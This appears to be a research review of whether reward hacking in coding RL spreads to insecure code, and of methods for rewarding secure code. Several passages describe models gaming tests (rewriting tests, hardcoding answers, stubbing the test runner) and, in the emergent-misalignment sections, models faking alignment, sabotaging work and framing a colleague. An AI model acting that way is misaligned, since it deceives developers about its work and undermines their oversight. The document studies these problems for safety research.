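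## Whether a habit of gaming tests spreads to careless security

Training that rewards cheating on tests might teach a model that, in general, passing checks matters more than doing the job. Such a model could also leave out protections that no test covers. This would be a second route to insecure code, besides the one on SafeSQL, where the reward directly favoured unsafe code.

Researchers have made three claims about how far cheating spreads, and each needs its own evidence. The narrowest is that a model repeats the same trick on new tasks. A broader claim is that it finds other tricks for beating tests. The broadest is that it behaves worse even where there is no test to beat. Careless security falls under the broadest claim, because taking an insecure shortcut isn't a way of cheating the tests.

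### From a number puzzle to programming problems

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which cheating is easy to measure. The model must use arithmetic to reach a target from a set of numbers, for example 22 from 3, 5 and 7. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which holds the test. An honest answer is `3 * 5 + 7`. The model can cheat by making the test always return true or by changing the target to a number that is easier to reach. It is rewarded if the test passes, and the researchers check the arithmetic separately.

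When the researchers trained eight models on this task with GRPO, only two learned to cheat. They then added a common preliminary step, training models to imitate solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept about 15,600 solutions that passed the test, of which about 1.2% were cheats. After that step and the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated at rates above 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B still didn't learn to cheat. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples before the imitation step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated and solved more puzzles than under any other remedy they tried.

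To see whether the habit carried over, the researchers gave the trained models HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. The models could see only up to three of the tests for each problem. Another model judged whether the solutions that passed these visible tests were cheats, for instance because they returned the expected values without calculating them. The share of cheats among these solutions rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

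The models also used different tricks on different tasks. In the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, but on HumanEval the models copied expected answers into their code. This is good evidence that other tricks appear. Khalifa and colleagues make the stronger claim that the models learned a disposition to exploit imperfect rewards. But the models still had tests they could game, so the result doesn't show what they do when there is nothing to exploit.

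EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that training models on examples of exploits mostly made them more consistent in using exploits they could already find when asked. After this training, GPT-OSS models exploited about a quarter of the tasks without being asked, and Qwen models exploited fewer than 5%. Exploits can also spread without training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that agents copied cheats from code that other agents had shared with them.

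Khalifa and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model cheated. With the largest penalty, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%. In the puzzle, a program can detect cheating by checking whether the model changed the test or the numbers. An insecure shortcut changes neither, so it would not trigger this penalty.

### Wrong fixes that earn the reward

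Training tasks for coding agents are more complicated than a number puzzle, and their tests have accidental gaps. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often such tests accept a wrong solution. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 try to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem, then ran each passing patch alongside the project's real fix and compared their behaviour.

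In 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports, the tests accepted a patch from an older model that behaved differently from the real fix. When the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the patches, the share rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. A different patch isn't always wrong, and the difference appeared on an input described in the bug report in only 8.2% of the tasks for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one. The 49 tasks come from only two projects.

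These figures describe what a model can get away with when it tries to cheat. Rajan also examined ordinary attempts by agents, using the solutions used to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Every solution had passed its tests. Of the 873 that Rajan ran, 19.4% gave a different result from the real fix on a case in the bug report. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and 5.4% of those in a second set of training data. No person checked these labels, and a second model that reviewed the first set judged a higher share to be wrong.

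Some of the wrong fixes were cheats, such as one that recognised the random numbers used in the test and returned stored answers. Others were insecure shortcuts. One removed the checks for an encrypted connection and the signature method from an OAuth endpoint, which issues tokens that let one program use an account on another. Another sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website even when the owner had turned that off.

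A model trained on these solutions can learn the unsafe code by imitation, without developing a general habit of cheating, so less secure code after training would not by itself show that cheating had spread. Rajan makes no claim about how the wrong fixes affect a model, and cites an experiment on simple Python problems in which leaky tests changed results on new problems by only 0.20 points.

### From cheating to sabotage

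The best-known evidence that gaming tests worsens a model's other behavior comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it on made-up documents that described them. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those cheats worked, which Anthropic had also used to train its real models.

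Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) summarise the results in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. The cheating models did worse on all of the researchers' tests of misalignment, meaning conduct that goes against what developers and users want. The models pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the models were never trained to behave this way.

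Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, training on human feedback about a wide range of situations, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat but mostly doesn't develop the wider misconduct. So the spread seems to depend on whether the model learns cheating as a form of wrongdoing, as well as on which tricks it learns.

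Three later studies tried similar training on models that anyone can download. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, followed the original design closely. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions failed. Yudelson and Ivanov told their models nothing about how to game the tests and let them find their own tricks.

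| Study | Models | Cheating | Misconduct outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Learned | Strong in all evaluations |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Learned in most runs | Inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Learned in most runs | Clear increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Learned | Almost none |

One of the most misaligned models in the study by Golechha and colleagues misbehaved mainly in one scenario, where it framed a human colleague for a legal violation in 65% of attempts. It misbehaved in at most 5.5% of attempts at each of the other scenarios.

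In the clearest comparison, Jose and Stastny trained some copies of the model on the same problems with the loopholes closed, and these copies did not become more misaligned. Inoculation prompting also worked. But when they first trained the model on documents that presented cheating as helpful, it expressed approval of cheating and then became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. A model's stated attitude to cheating was therefore a poor guide to how the habit would spread.

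Yudelson and Ivanov's models also cheated much more often in new environments. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The researchers tried to provoke wider misconduct by telling the model during training that cheating was evil while still rewarding it for cheating, but nothing changed. They think the models learned specific tricks rather than a general disposition to misbehave. A commenter on their post wrote that several earlier attempts to produce wider misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published studies overstate how easily it happens.

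These results don't settle whether gaming tests makes a model careless about security, because most of the tests measure malice, such as whether the model will blackmail someone, frame a colleague or mislead its developers when given the chance. A model can leave out a certificate check without malice, and it would do so while coding, where the cheating spread most reliably. It could score zero on every test of misalignment and still have become careless about protections, while a model that sabotages its developers' research might write an ordinary order lookup as safely as before.

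### A model with a rule against cheating

Developers often train models to follow a written set of principles. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, November 2026) tested whether such principles survive training that rewards breaking them. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b to follow five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained it in coding environments from Yudelson and Ivanov's study where it could cheat, and gave the original model the same training for comparison.

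The cheating measurements used tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a solution can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the rule also learned to cheat on such tasks. Devoting about a quarter of the training to questions that rewarded following the rules did not reduce the cheating.

The rule still had some effect, however, on written tasks unlike the training. In one such task, the model has to write a thank-you note and is told that the score depends on how often words like "grateful" appear. Even after training that rewarded cheating, the models with the rule gamed tasks like this about half as often as the original model. So they still followed the rule better elsewhere, even though they broke it in coding, where training had rewarded that.

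A model might stop following a principle such as "protect users' data" when coding for the same reason. The parallel is imperfect, because this training rewarded breaking the rule itself, whereas many functional tests pass with or without a protection and so don't reward leaving it out.

Extreme misconduct stayed near zero in this study too. One model with the rules lied more often after learning to cheat, but lying also rose after training on ordinary bug fixes that had not been made easy to cheat on, so learning to cheat may not explain the increase.

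### Training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse direction in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers in conversations unrelated to programming, including claims that humans should be enslaved. Yudelson and Ivanov repeated this training with the two models that had not become misaligned from cheating, and both became misaligned.

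For this result, the researchers chose insecure code as the starting point and measured what followed from it. The models imitated examples, with no tests to pass and no reward to earn. The result therefore doesn't show that test rewards cause insecure code, though people sometimes cite it as a link between rewards, insecure code and bad conduct. If insecure code leads to misconduct, it doesn't follow that misconduct leads to insecure code, or that cheating leads to either.

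Gaming tests and writing insecure code could be connected, since cheating and insecure code have both led to similar misconduct in some models and so may strengthen the same bad character. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed that when training can adjust only a small part of a model, making the whole model worse may be the easiest way to make it write insecure code. In Cundy's tests, misalignment peaked when the adjustable part was medium-sized, which only partly fits this idea. If cheating also changed a model's whole character, its code might become less secure. But that change should also be visible in the model's other conduct, and it was not visible in Yudelson and Ivanov's models.

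*Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* points out that developers are unlikely to deliberately train a model on insecure code. Rajan's OAuth example shows that some gets into training data by accident. Betley and colleagues used a dataset made up of insecure code, so their result doesn't show what a few such examples among thousands would do.

### The missing measurement

No study appears to have measured how often a model's ordinary code is vulnerable before and after training that taught it to cheat, so the link from cheating to careless security is an inference. Li and colleagues make this inference when they argue that pursuing visible goals can favour code without safeguards, but their experiments changed the request, not the model's training. Yao and colleagues found that training a model only on functionality made its database code less secure, but direct selection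 of less secure code during training can explain that result without any cheating.

An appendix to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), on models trained on examples of cheating, comes close to testing this. It includes instructions for a judge model to rate how insecure a piece of code is from 0 to 100. But the paper presents the rating as a measure of solution quality, and such a rating is much weaker evidence of insecurity than a successful attack. Side effects get little attention in this field. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving models' code, only 15 of 124 studies measured any quality that they weren't trying to improve.

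A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same programming-contest problems. Some copies would have loopholes in their tests, some would have the loopholes closed, and some would have both the loopholes and an inoculation prompt. Contest problems rarely offer a choice between safe and unsafe code, so any difference in security would have to come from the cheating.

Each copy would then write features such as the order lookup, and hidden functional tests and hidden attacks would check whether each feature works and is secure. The right measure is the share of working features that are secure, since a model that has learned to cheat may also get fewer features working.

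The researchers should run these tasks once with and once without a note that a reviewer will check security. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run more often did what they believed their grader wanted, even when users or developers wanted something else. A model like that might leave out protections only when it expects no one to check them.

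| Where the cheating copies write less secure code than the honest ones | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In every condition | Learning to cheat makes the model a more careless programmer |
| Only in copies trained without the inoculation prompt | Cheating changes the model's wider character, which affects its code |
| Only when there is no note about a reviewer | The model does what it expects the grader to check |
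| Nowhere | Cheating on tests does not spread to security in this model |

Much of the training needed for such an experiment has already been done. Golechha and colleagues have published their trained models, which learned to cheat on contest problems, and they trained comparison models with the loopholes closed. Their smaller models would probably get few features working in a large project, so short tasks like CWEval's would suit them better. If half of the comparison models' working code were secure, distinguishing a drop of ten percentage points from chance would take nearly 400 working solutions from each group, or at least four attempts at each of CWEval's 119 tasks. The actual number would be higher, because repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, and because training runs that differ only by chance can produce quite different models.

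## Adding security to the training signal

A reward for passing tests can make unsafe code more common, so the obvious remedy is to reward security too. In the REAL experiment, adding an analyser's score to the functional reward prevented the collapse on SafeSQL with almost no loss of working code. But those models wrote short programs in a single answer, while a coding agent works on whole projects and often fails to get the feature working at all. Its developers have to decide how much to reward a solution that works but is unsafe, and they need a reliable way to detect that it is unsafe.

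### What secure runs have in common

Before designing SecureVibe, their method for training agents, Wang, Peng and colleagues looked for what agents do differently when their code turns out secure. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to label three activities in agents' work on SusVibes: planning for a security risk, adding a protection, and writing or running a security check.

Qwen 3.5 35B planned and tested for hidden risks less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But general attention to security was not enough. Across 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol, passing the security tests had a correlation of 0.47 with adding a protection against the task's actual danger, 0.29 with planning for that danger, and 0.20 with testing for it. The correlation with security checks of any kind was slightly negative, at −0.19.

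The 0.47 figure is partly true by definition, because passing mostly requires adding the right protection. Agents may test more on difficult tasks, which could explain the negative figure, so it doesn't show that irrelevant checks do harm. Still, the results suggest that agents need practice identifying which danger a request involves.

### Four kinds of training example

SecureVibe starts with imitation. A larger open model, MiniMax M2.7, made 20 attempts at each of 240 tasks, and the researchers kept only the successful ones. Of these tasks, 100 came from PatchEval-Gen, which asks for features in real projects and which the researchers built in the same way as SusVibes. The other 140 came from AutoBaxBench, a collection of web backends to write from scratch, similar to BaxBench. Qwen 3.5 35B then learned from four kinds of example:

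| Kind of example | What the model receives | What it learns to produce | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality-focused coding | An ordinary feature request | A working, secure feature | 505 |
| Security-focused coding | The request and the type of weakness or a description of the vulnerability | A working, secure feature | 938 |
| Security planning | The request and a list of possible weaknesses | The weaknesses that apply | 95 |
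| Security testing | The request and the actual weakness | A test that the vulnerable code fails and the fixed code passes | 110 |

To see whether the planning and testing examples helped, the researchers trained another copy of the model on 1,670 coding examples alone. This copy's joint pass rate on 420 other AutoBaxBench tasks was 24.1%, compared with 32.2% for the copy trained on all four kinds of examples and 18.5% for the untrained model. The roughly 200 planning and testing examples therefore seem to have raised the rate by about eight percentage points, well beyond the variation between repeated runs.

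Neither trained copy beat the untrained model on the real projects, which were harder. On 100 other PatchEval-Gen tasks, the untrained model reached 13.3%, the copy trained on all four kinds 12.7%, and the copy trained only on coding 10.0%.

### When the reward still favours unsafe code

After imitation, Wang, Peng and colleagues continued with GRPO, using a reward with five levels:

| Result of the attempt | Reward |
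|---|---|
| Submits no changes | −1 |
| Submits changes that can't be applied to the project | −0.75 |
| Fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
| Passes only the functional tests | 0.5 |
| Passes the functional and security tests | 1 |

Code that doesn't work gets −0.5 even if it passes the security tests, so a model can't profit from submitting a program that does nothing. The scale also ranks safe code above unsafe code. But what GRPO reinforces depends on each attempt's advantage within its group. The next table gives the advantage of each type of attempt in four possible groups of eight:

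| Attempts in the group | Safe and working | Unsafe but working | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 safe, 3 unsafe, 4 not working | +1.61 | +0.75 | −0.96 |
| 4 unsafe, 4 not working | – | +1 | −1 |
| 4 safe, 2 unsafe, 2 not working | +0.82 | 0 | −1.63 |
| 4 safe, 4 unsafe | +1 | −1 | – |

In the first group, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.583. An unsafe working attempt earns 0.5, so its advantage is (0.5 − 0.0625) / 0.583, or about 0.75. Because this is positive, training makes the unsafe code more likely. The three unsafe attempts have a total advantage of about 2.25, compared with 1.61 for the safe one. With a test-only reward, these totals would have been 3 and 1, so the security reward narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it.

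In the second group, no attempt is safe, so the advantages are the same as under a test-only reward. SecureVibe keeps such groups, because it discards a group only if all the rewards are equal or none is positive. Therefore, if the model never writes a particular defence, this training reinforces the unsafe code whenever some attempts work and others don't.

Training makes unsafe working code less likely only if the group's average reward is above 0.5. Relative to that level, each safe attempt adds half a point to the total and each failure subtracts a whole point, so safe attempts must outnumber failures by more than two to one. The last group meets this condition because all its attempts work. A test-only reward would provide no training signal for that group because every attempt would receive the same reward.

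While many attempts still fail, the reward therefore mainly trains the model to get features working, whether safely or not. It discourages unsafe code once the model rarely fails. After imitation, 62% of the model's attempts on the PatchEval-Gen tasks worked, and 13% of all attempts were also secure. A typical group of eight would then contain one safe attempt, four unsafe ones and three failures, and training would still reinforce the unsafe code. If developers stop training at this stage, or choose tasks that stay too hard, they may get an agent that produces more working features and more vulnerabilities.

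One way to avoid this is to train for functionality first and add the security reward on tasks the model can already solve. Another is to give unsafe code no reward. With a reward of 1 for passing both sets of tests and 0 for everything else, the safe attempt in the first group would get +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each. But the model would no longer learn that working code is better than broken code, and it would learn nothing from a group without a safe attempt. During reinforcement learning on PatchEval-Gen, only about 15% of attempts passed both sets of tests. If that chance were the same for every task, 27% of groups of eight would contain no such attempt. The true share is probably higher because successes cluster on easier tasks.

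These are predictions from the formula. Wang, Peng and colleagues didn't compare different reward scales or schedules.

### Learning from hints when successes are rare

The second version of SecureVibe has another source of guidance, which the researchers call hint-guided self-distillation. The same model acts as both student and teacher. As the student, it sees the ordinary request and writes an attempt. As the teacher, it also sees a security hint, and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each next piece of the student's text. Training reduces the difference:

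`loss = Σ D( p(next | request, hint, text so far) ‖ p(next | request, text so far) )`

Here `p` is the model's set of probabilities for the next piece of text, and `D` measures how far apart the two sets are. The sum runs over the whole attempt.

For the order lookup, the hint might be that the name `x' OR 'a'='a` must not return anyone's order. With that hint, the model would probably give a higher probability to a question mark placeholder where the name goes in the query. Training then raises that probability for the model without the hint, even if none of its own attempts was safe. The model also gets separate guidance on each part of its code.

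GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the hints at four levels of detail after seeing the security tests. The least detailed hints named only the type of weakness and barely improved security. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they named the weakness in SusVibes prompts. The most detailed hints, which included actual attack inputs and the correct response to them, helped much more. Agents seem to have more trouble recognising a weakness in the code at hand than knowing its name.

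This version also kept the reward from the tests, so the comparison is between reinforcement learning with and without hints.

### Results on new projects and new weaknesses

The training helped on tasks the model hadn't practised. Reinforcement learning worked best on BaxBench, where SecureVibe raised the joint pass rate by up to 6.9 percentage points. The hints worked best on SusVibes, where the share of working solutions also rose by up to 13.6 points. Wang, Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model succeeded in training. About 30% of its attempts at the AutoBaxBench backends passed both sets of tests, twice the share for the real projects in PatchEval-Gen.

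Some of the tasks involve types of weakness that appeared nowhere in the training data. These are the number of tasks solved:

| Tasks with new types of weakness | Untrained | After imitation | With reinforcement learning | With hints as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes (78): working | 16 | 24 | 26 | 30 |
| SusVibes: working and secure | 6 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| BaxBench (140): working | 44 | 47 | 55 | 56 |
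| BaxBench: working and secure | 15 | 19 | 25 | 19 |

On SusVibes, the version with hints solved nine more tasks securely than the untrained model, a gain of 11.5 points. Writing more working code accounts for about five of the nine, because 38% of the untrained model's working solutions were already secure. The other four came from raising that share to 50%. On BaxBench, reinforcement learning raised the share from 34% to 45%, while the version with hints left it at 34%.

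Some of these new weaknesses closely resemble ones in the training data, because a type counted as new if its exact CWE number was missing from that data. For example, one of the three new types in BaxBench is unsafe file upload, which resembles path traversal (tricking a program into using a file outside its folder), and the training data included many examples of path traversal. Reinforcement learning never produced a successful attempt for file upload in training. The version with hints did better on it, probably because its hints on path traversal were so detailed.

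The earlier gains of 0.3 to 3.3 points from adding reinforcement learning are less reliable than these. They were measured on the 100 PatchEval-Gen and 420 AutoBaxBench tasks left over after imitation. According to the paper's appendix, reinforcement learning used the same tasks, so the model was probably tested on tasks it had trained on.

The training did not make the model worse at ordinary programming. On the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, the untrained model solved 60.9% of the tasks, and the three trained versions solved between 63.4% and 65.0%.

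### Security tests that reject safe code

All of this depends on accurate security tests. Unsafe code receives full reward if the tests miss its flaw. Tests can also reject safe solutions, which then earn no more reward than unsafe ones, so the model may learn to reproduce one particular fix.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured both errors while building AuraForge, a system that writes security tests for training. They compared model-written tests with the tests that came with the original human fixes, using 2,450 working solutions by agents. When the two disagreed, they ran an attack to find out which was right.

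| | Tests from the human fix | AuraForge's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe solutions rejected | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Safe solutions rejected | 16.7% | 2.8% |

The human-written tests wrongly rejected safe solutions mostly because they required a detail of the original fix. For example, a program can safely keep visitors who haven't logged in from seeing a page by showing an error or redirecting them to the login page, but a test that expects the error rejects the redirect. AuraForge avoids most of these wrong rejections by checking the effect of an attack, in this case whether the visitor gets to see the page. For 18% of the tasks with at least one safe solution, the human-written tests rejected every safe solution, so a training reward based on them would never have rewarded a success on those tasks.

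The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to imitate solutions that had passed the tests. On SusVibes, its joint pass rate rose from 2.1% to 4.8% with the human tests and 5.9% with AuraForge's. On a new set of 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, it rose from zero to 6.1% and 8.5%, respectively.

In both cases, the advantage over the human tests is only two tasks. Many fixes come without a human test, so AuraForge also supplied about twice as many training tasks, which may explain the difference. The researchers have not yet used AuraForge's tests as a reward for reinforcement learning, where wrong rejections could do more harm.

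### Attacking the code during training

Writing tests for every training task in advance takes a lot of work. A static analyser or a model that reads the code can score any program, but both make many mistakes. FALCON, which Le and colleagues released in October 2026, attacks the program and then judges the result of the attack.

First, a model called the attacker writes short scripts that call the new code with hostile input. For the order lookup, one script could pass the name `x' OR 'a'='a`. The attacker doesn't predict the correct answer, because models often get these predictions wrong.

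FALCON then checks the scripts themselves, because a careless script can produce a false alarm. For example, it might replace the function it is supposed to attack, or open the secret file itself and then report a leak. FALCON rejects a script if it does either, or if the record of function calls shows that it never reached the code under test. When Le and colleagues used FALCON with agents on SusVibes, it rejected 11% of the scripts.

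The remaining scripts run in an isolated environment, which records a trace of the inputs, results, errors and any attempt to run a command or reach the network. FALCON then judges the trace in up to three stages. It looks for a crash, applies 21 fixed rules for the visible effects of known weaknesses, and passes unclear cases to a language model. To make these effects easier to spot, the scripts put marker strings in their input. If a marker appears in a system command, outside text has reached that command.

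A trace is much easier to judge than source code. On CWEval's tests, which have known answers, GPT-5.2 was correct 88% of the time when given a trace and 61% when given the source code. The crash check and fixed rules were correct 97.5% of the time without a model. These figures measure only the judging, because the inputs came from CWEval. FALCON can still miss a flaw if the attacker never generates an input that exposes it.

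Le and colleagues left out the language model when they used FALCON as a training reward, and penalised a program only if a crash or a rule showed a violation. A program that no script could test got the full security reward. They chose this lenient policy because repeated false alarms could push a model towards writing overly defensive code that doesn't work.

### When the reward rises and security falls

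Le and colleagues then compared several security rewards by using them to train the same models, the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, on the SecCodePLT+ tasks. Each reward was the average of the unit-test pass rate and a security score. That score came from REAL's static analyser, from SecCodePRM (a model trained to rate the security of code), from FALCON, or from the average of two of these. Hidden functional and security tests, which played no part in any reward, then measured the joint pass rate:

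| Source of the security score | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned scorer | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Static analyser and learned scorer | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON and static analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and learned scorer | 52.0% | 77.3% |

All of the models steadily raised their own training reward, so a developer who watched only that number would have judged every run a success. But at 3B, performance on the hidden tests fell late in training with the learned scorer, as it did with the analyser described earlier. Researchers call this over-optimisation. An imperfect score can be useful at first, but with enough training, a model finds code that earns a high score without being secure.

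Averaging the analyser's score with the learned scorer's did not help, perhaps because the models found code that scored well on both. Combining either one with FALCON did help. A successful attack lowers FALCON's score, however high the other score is. The analyser or learned scorer can also provide some guidance on flaws that FALCON's scripts never reach, which would explain why both combinations beat FALCON alone.

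The experiment has limits. To save time, Le and colleagues had a small model write the attack scripts just once, before training, after reading the untrained model's solutions. They acknowledge that a model trained against the same scripts for long enough could learn to withstand only those. The hidden tests also run the program, as FALCON does, so they may favour FALCON over judges that read the code. The experiment also had no model trained only on functional tests.

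An analyser can still be useful despite over-optimisation. The 7B model trained on the analyser reached 57% on the hidden tests. A similar model scored 62% in Yao and colleagues' evaluation, which used the analyser for grading, so most of that model's apparent security was probably real.

### Learned scores, marked tokens and written rules

Three other methods trained models that write code in a single answer. Each deals with a different weakness of the security reward.

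SecCoderX, by Wu, Du and colleagues, uses a learned judge, because static analysers are slow, cover a fixed set of flaws and often can't process an incomplete program. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on known vulnerable and repaired code. They also generated 24,000 requests likely to invite a particular type of vulnerability, so the judge has to look for only that type. Since most of these requests had no tests, the reward compares each program with the model's answer before training:

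`reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)`

The security score is 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length score is 1 for a program about as long as the old one and −2 for one that is much shorter or longer. Similarity measures how alike the two programs' structures are, from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted program with no flaw, a normal length and a similarity of 0.8 earns 7.6, while a flawed one of the same length earns 2. An empty answer counts as flawless but earns −3 because its length score is −2.

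Across two benchmarks, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder improved from 32.5% to 35.8% on a combined measure of security and functionality, a relative gain of about 10%. The judge is a weak point because, on four collections of labelled code, it found 81% of the vulnerable programs, but 41% of the programs it flagged were safe. The reward also doesn't include a test of whether a program works. It uses similarity to the earlier answer instead, and that answer may have been wrong.

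When a whole program gets a single score, its safe and unsafe lines get the same credit. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called SRCode. A teacher model marks the tokens (the small pieces in which a model writes text) that implement a protection, and each marked token earns a bonus. If the program has a vulnerability, SRCode spreads a penalty evenly over all the program's tokens.

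After this training, the joint pass rate of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on CWEval rose from 28.9% to 38.5% for C and C++, and from 45.0% to 54.2% for Python. The bonus for marked tokens seems to matter, since the same training without it reached only 30.8% for C and C++. However, the results are limited by the teacher's judgement. Quan and colleagues also tested mostly C and C++, where many flaws are small, local mistakes that suit this approach. The bonus could also encourage a model to add protections the code doesn't need.

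PurpCode teaches a model to recall written security rules before it answers. For example, the model learns to respond to a request to load a settings file by recalling the rule on checking input and choosing `yaml.safe_load`, the safe method. PurpCode then trains the model with GRPO, using Amazon's CodeGuru analyser to check the code's security. Liu and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter version was safer than o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, two leading models of the time, on tests of both secure coding and refusing to help attackers.

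Liu and colleagues reserve full marks for answers that contain code, and set the reward at 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal and 0 for vulnerable code. They kept the refusal reward this high because some of the training requests deserve a refusal. But on any secure-coding task where the model has less than an 80% chance of writing secure code, refusing earns a higher average reward than trying. To counter this, they added ordinary programming problems and basic security questions on which they penalise unnecessary refusals, and they report fewer such refusals overall.

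PurpCode also covers only Python. When Quan and colleagues tested its 14-billion-parameter version, it solved 52.0% of CWEval's Python tasks securely but only 25.0% of those in C and C++, less than the untrained 7B model did.

### Whether security training costs functionality

Developers have reason to worry that a model trained to be careful will write code that doesn't work, because this happened with earlier methods. SVEN (2023) and SafeCoder (2024) trained models on examples of code from vulnerability fixes, without a reward. ProSec, another method from 2024, trained models to prefer the repaired version of a program to the vulnerable one. Wu, Du and colleagues compared SafeCoder and ProSec with SecCoderX on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B:

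| Training | General problems solved | Functionality on security tasks | Secure and functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 57% | 32% |
| SafeCoder | 62% | 40% | 20% |
| ProSec | 60% | 37% | 21% |
| SecCoderX | 83% | 56% | 36% |

In one comparison, models trained with SafeCoder and ProSec lost so much functionality that they produced code that was both secure and functional less often than before. Both methods mix ordinary programming examples into the training to prevent this. The comparison comes from a team that developed a rival method and had to train ProSec's 7B version itself. But Quan and colleagues, who also developed a rival method, found a similar loss for SafeCoder.

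The newer methods mostly avoid this loss. SecureVibe's models got better at fixing ordinary bugs, and SRCode's 7B model did slightly better on one set of general problems and equally well on another. SecureVibe rewards security only when the code works, while SecCoderX keeps the program close to one the model could already write. Guo and colleagues likewise recommend aiming for the joint pass rate.

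These results contradict the claim that security training must make a model worse at programming, but they don't prove that it does no harm. SecureVibe's model also learned from a much larger one, which could have improved its programming enough to hide a small loss. Its hints also sometimes drew the model's attention away from the feature. On the PatchEval-Gen and AutoBaxBench tasks, the version with hints produced working code 0.9 to 2 percentage points less often than the version trained only by imitation.

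SecureVibe, FALCON, AuraForge and SRCode each trained an openly available Qwen model, even though most of SecureVibe's researchers worked at Microsoft Research. None of the papers describes how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trains its own agents to write secure code. The largest of these models has 35 billion parameters and got far fewer features working than GPT-5.6 Sol on SusVibes. The same security reward might work better on a stronger model, because an agent that rarely fails would produce more groups of attempts that differ only in safety.

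## Prompts, checks and tools around the agent

Few users of a coding agent can retrain its model, but anyone can change its instructions, the checks that run while it works and the rules for accepting its changes. Each of these measures addresses some causes of insecure code better than others. For example, a security reminder can prompt a model to apply security practices it has already learned, but it can't supply a missing payment key.

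### Before writing: naming the risk

Zhao and colleagues compared three prompts on the 186 SusVibes tasks, using Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. The first was the general security reminder from their main runs. The second listed all the weakness types in the benchmark and told the agent to pick the relevant ones before writing any code. The third named the weakness that the task tests.

| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
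|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2% |
| Agent picks the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 35.5% |
| Prompt names the true weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 40.3% |

When the agent picked the weaknesses itself, the share of working but insecure code fell by almost ten percentage points. The share of secure, working code rose by only 2.7 points, while the share of broken features rose by about seven. That may still be an improvement for a login page, since a broken page rarely goes online. The gains in secure code amount to five or six tasks, so they could be due to chance.

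Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements. It picked an average of 7.2 weaknesses per task, while a typical task involves only one, so most of its precautions did not address the task's actual weakness. It picked only 56% of the true weaknesses in tasks where its code worked but was insecure, and 67% where its code both worked and was secure.

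Every run included at least the general reminder, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reminder itself hurts performance. Al Mamun and Uddin tested this more directly by running Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 five times on each of 48 short CWEval tasks. One prompt told the agent to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified, and the other asked for code that was both functional and secure. The table also includes their own system, SecGent, running the same model.

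| Set-up | Working | Secure | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, functional prompt | 94.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Claude Code, security prompt | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% |
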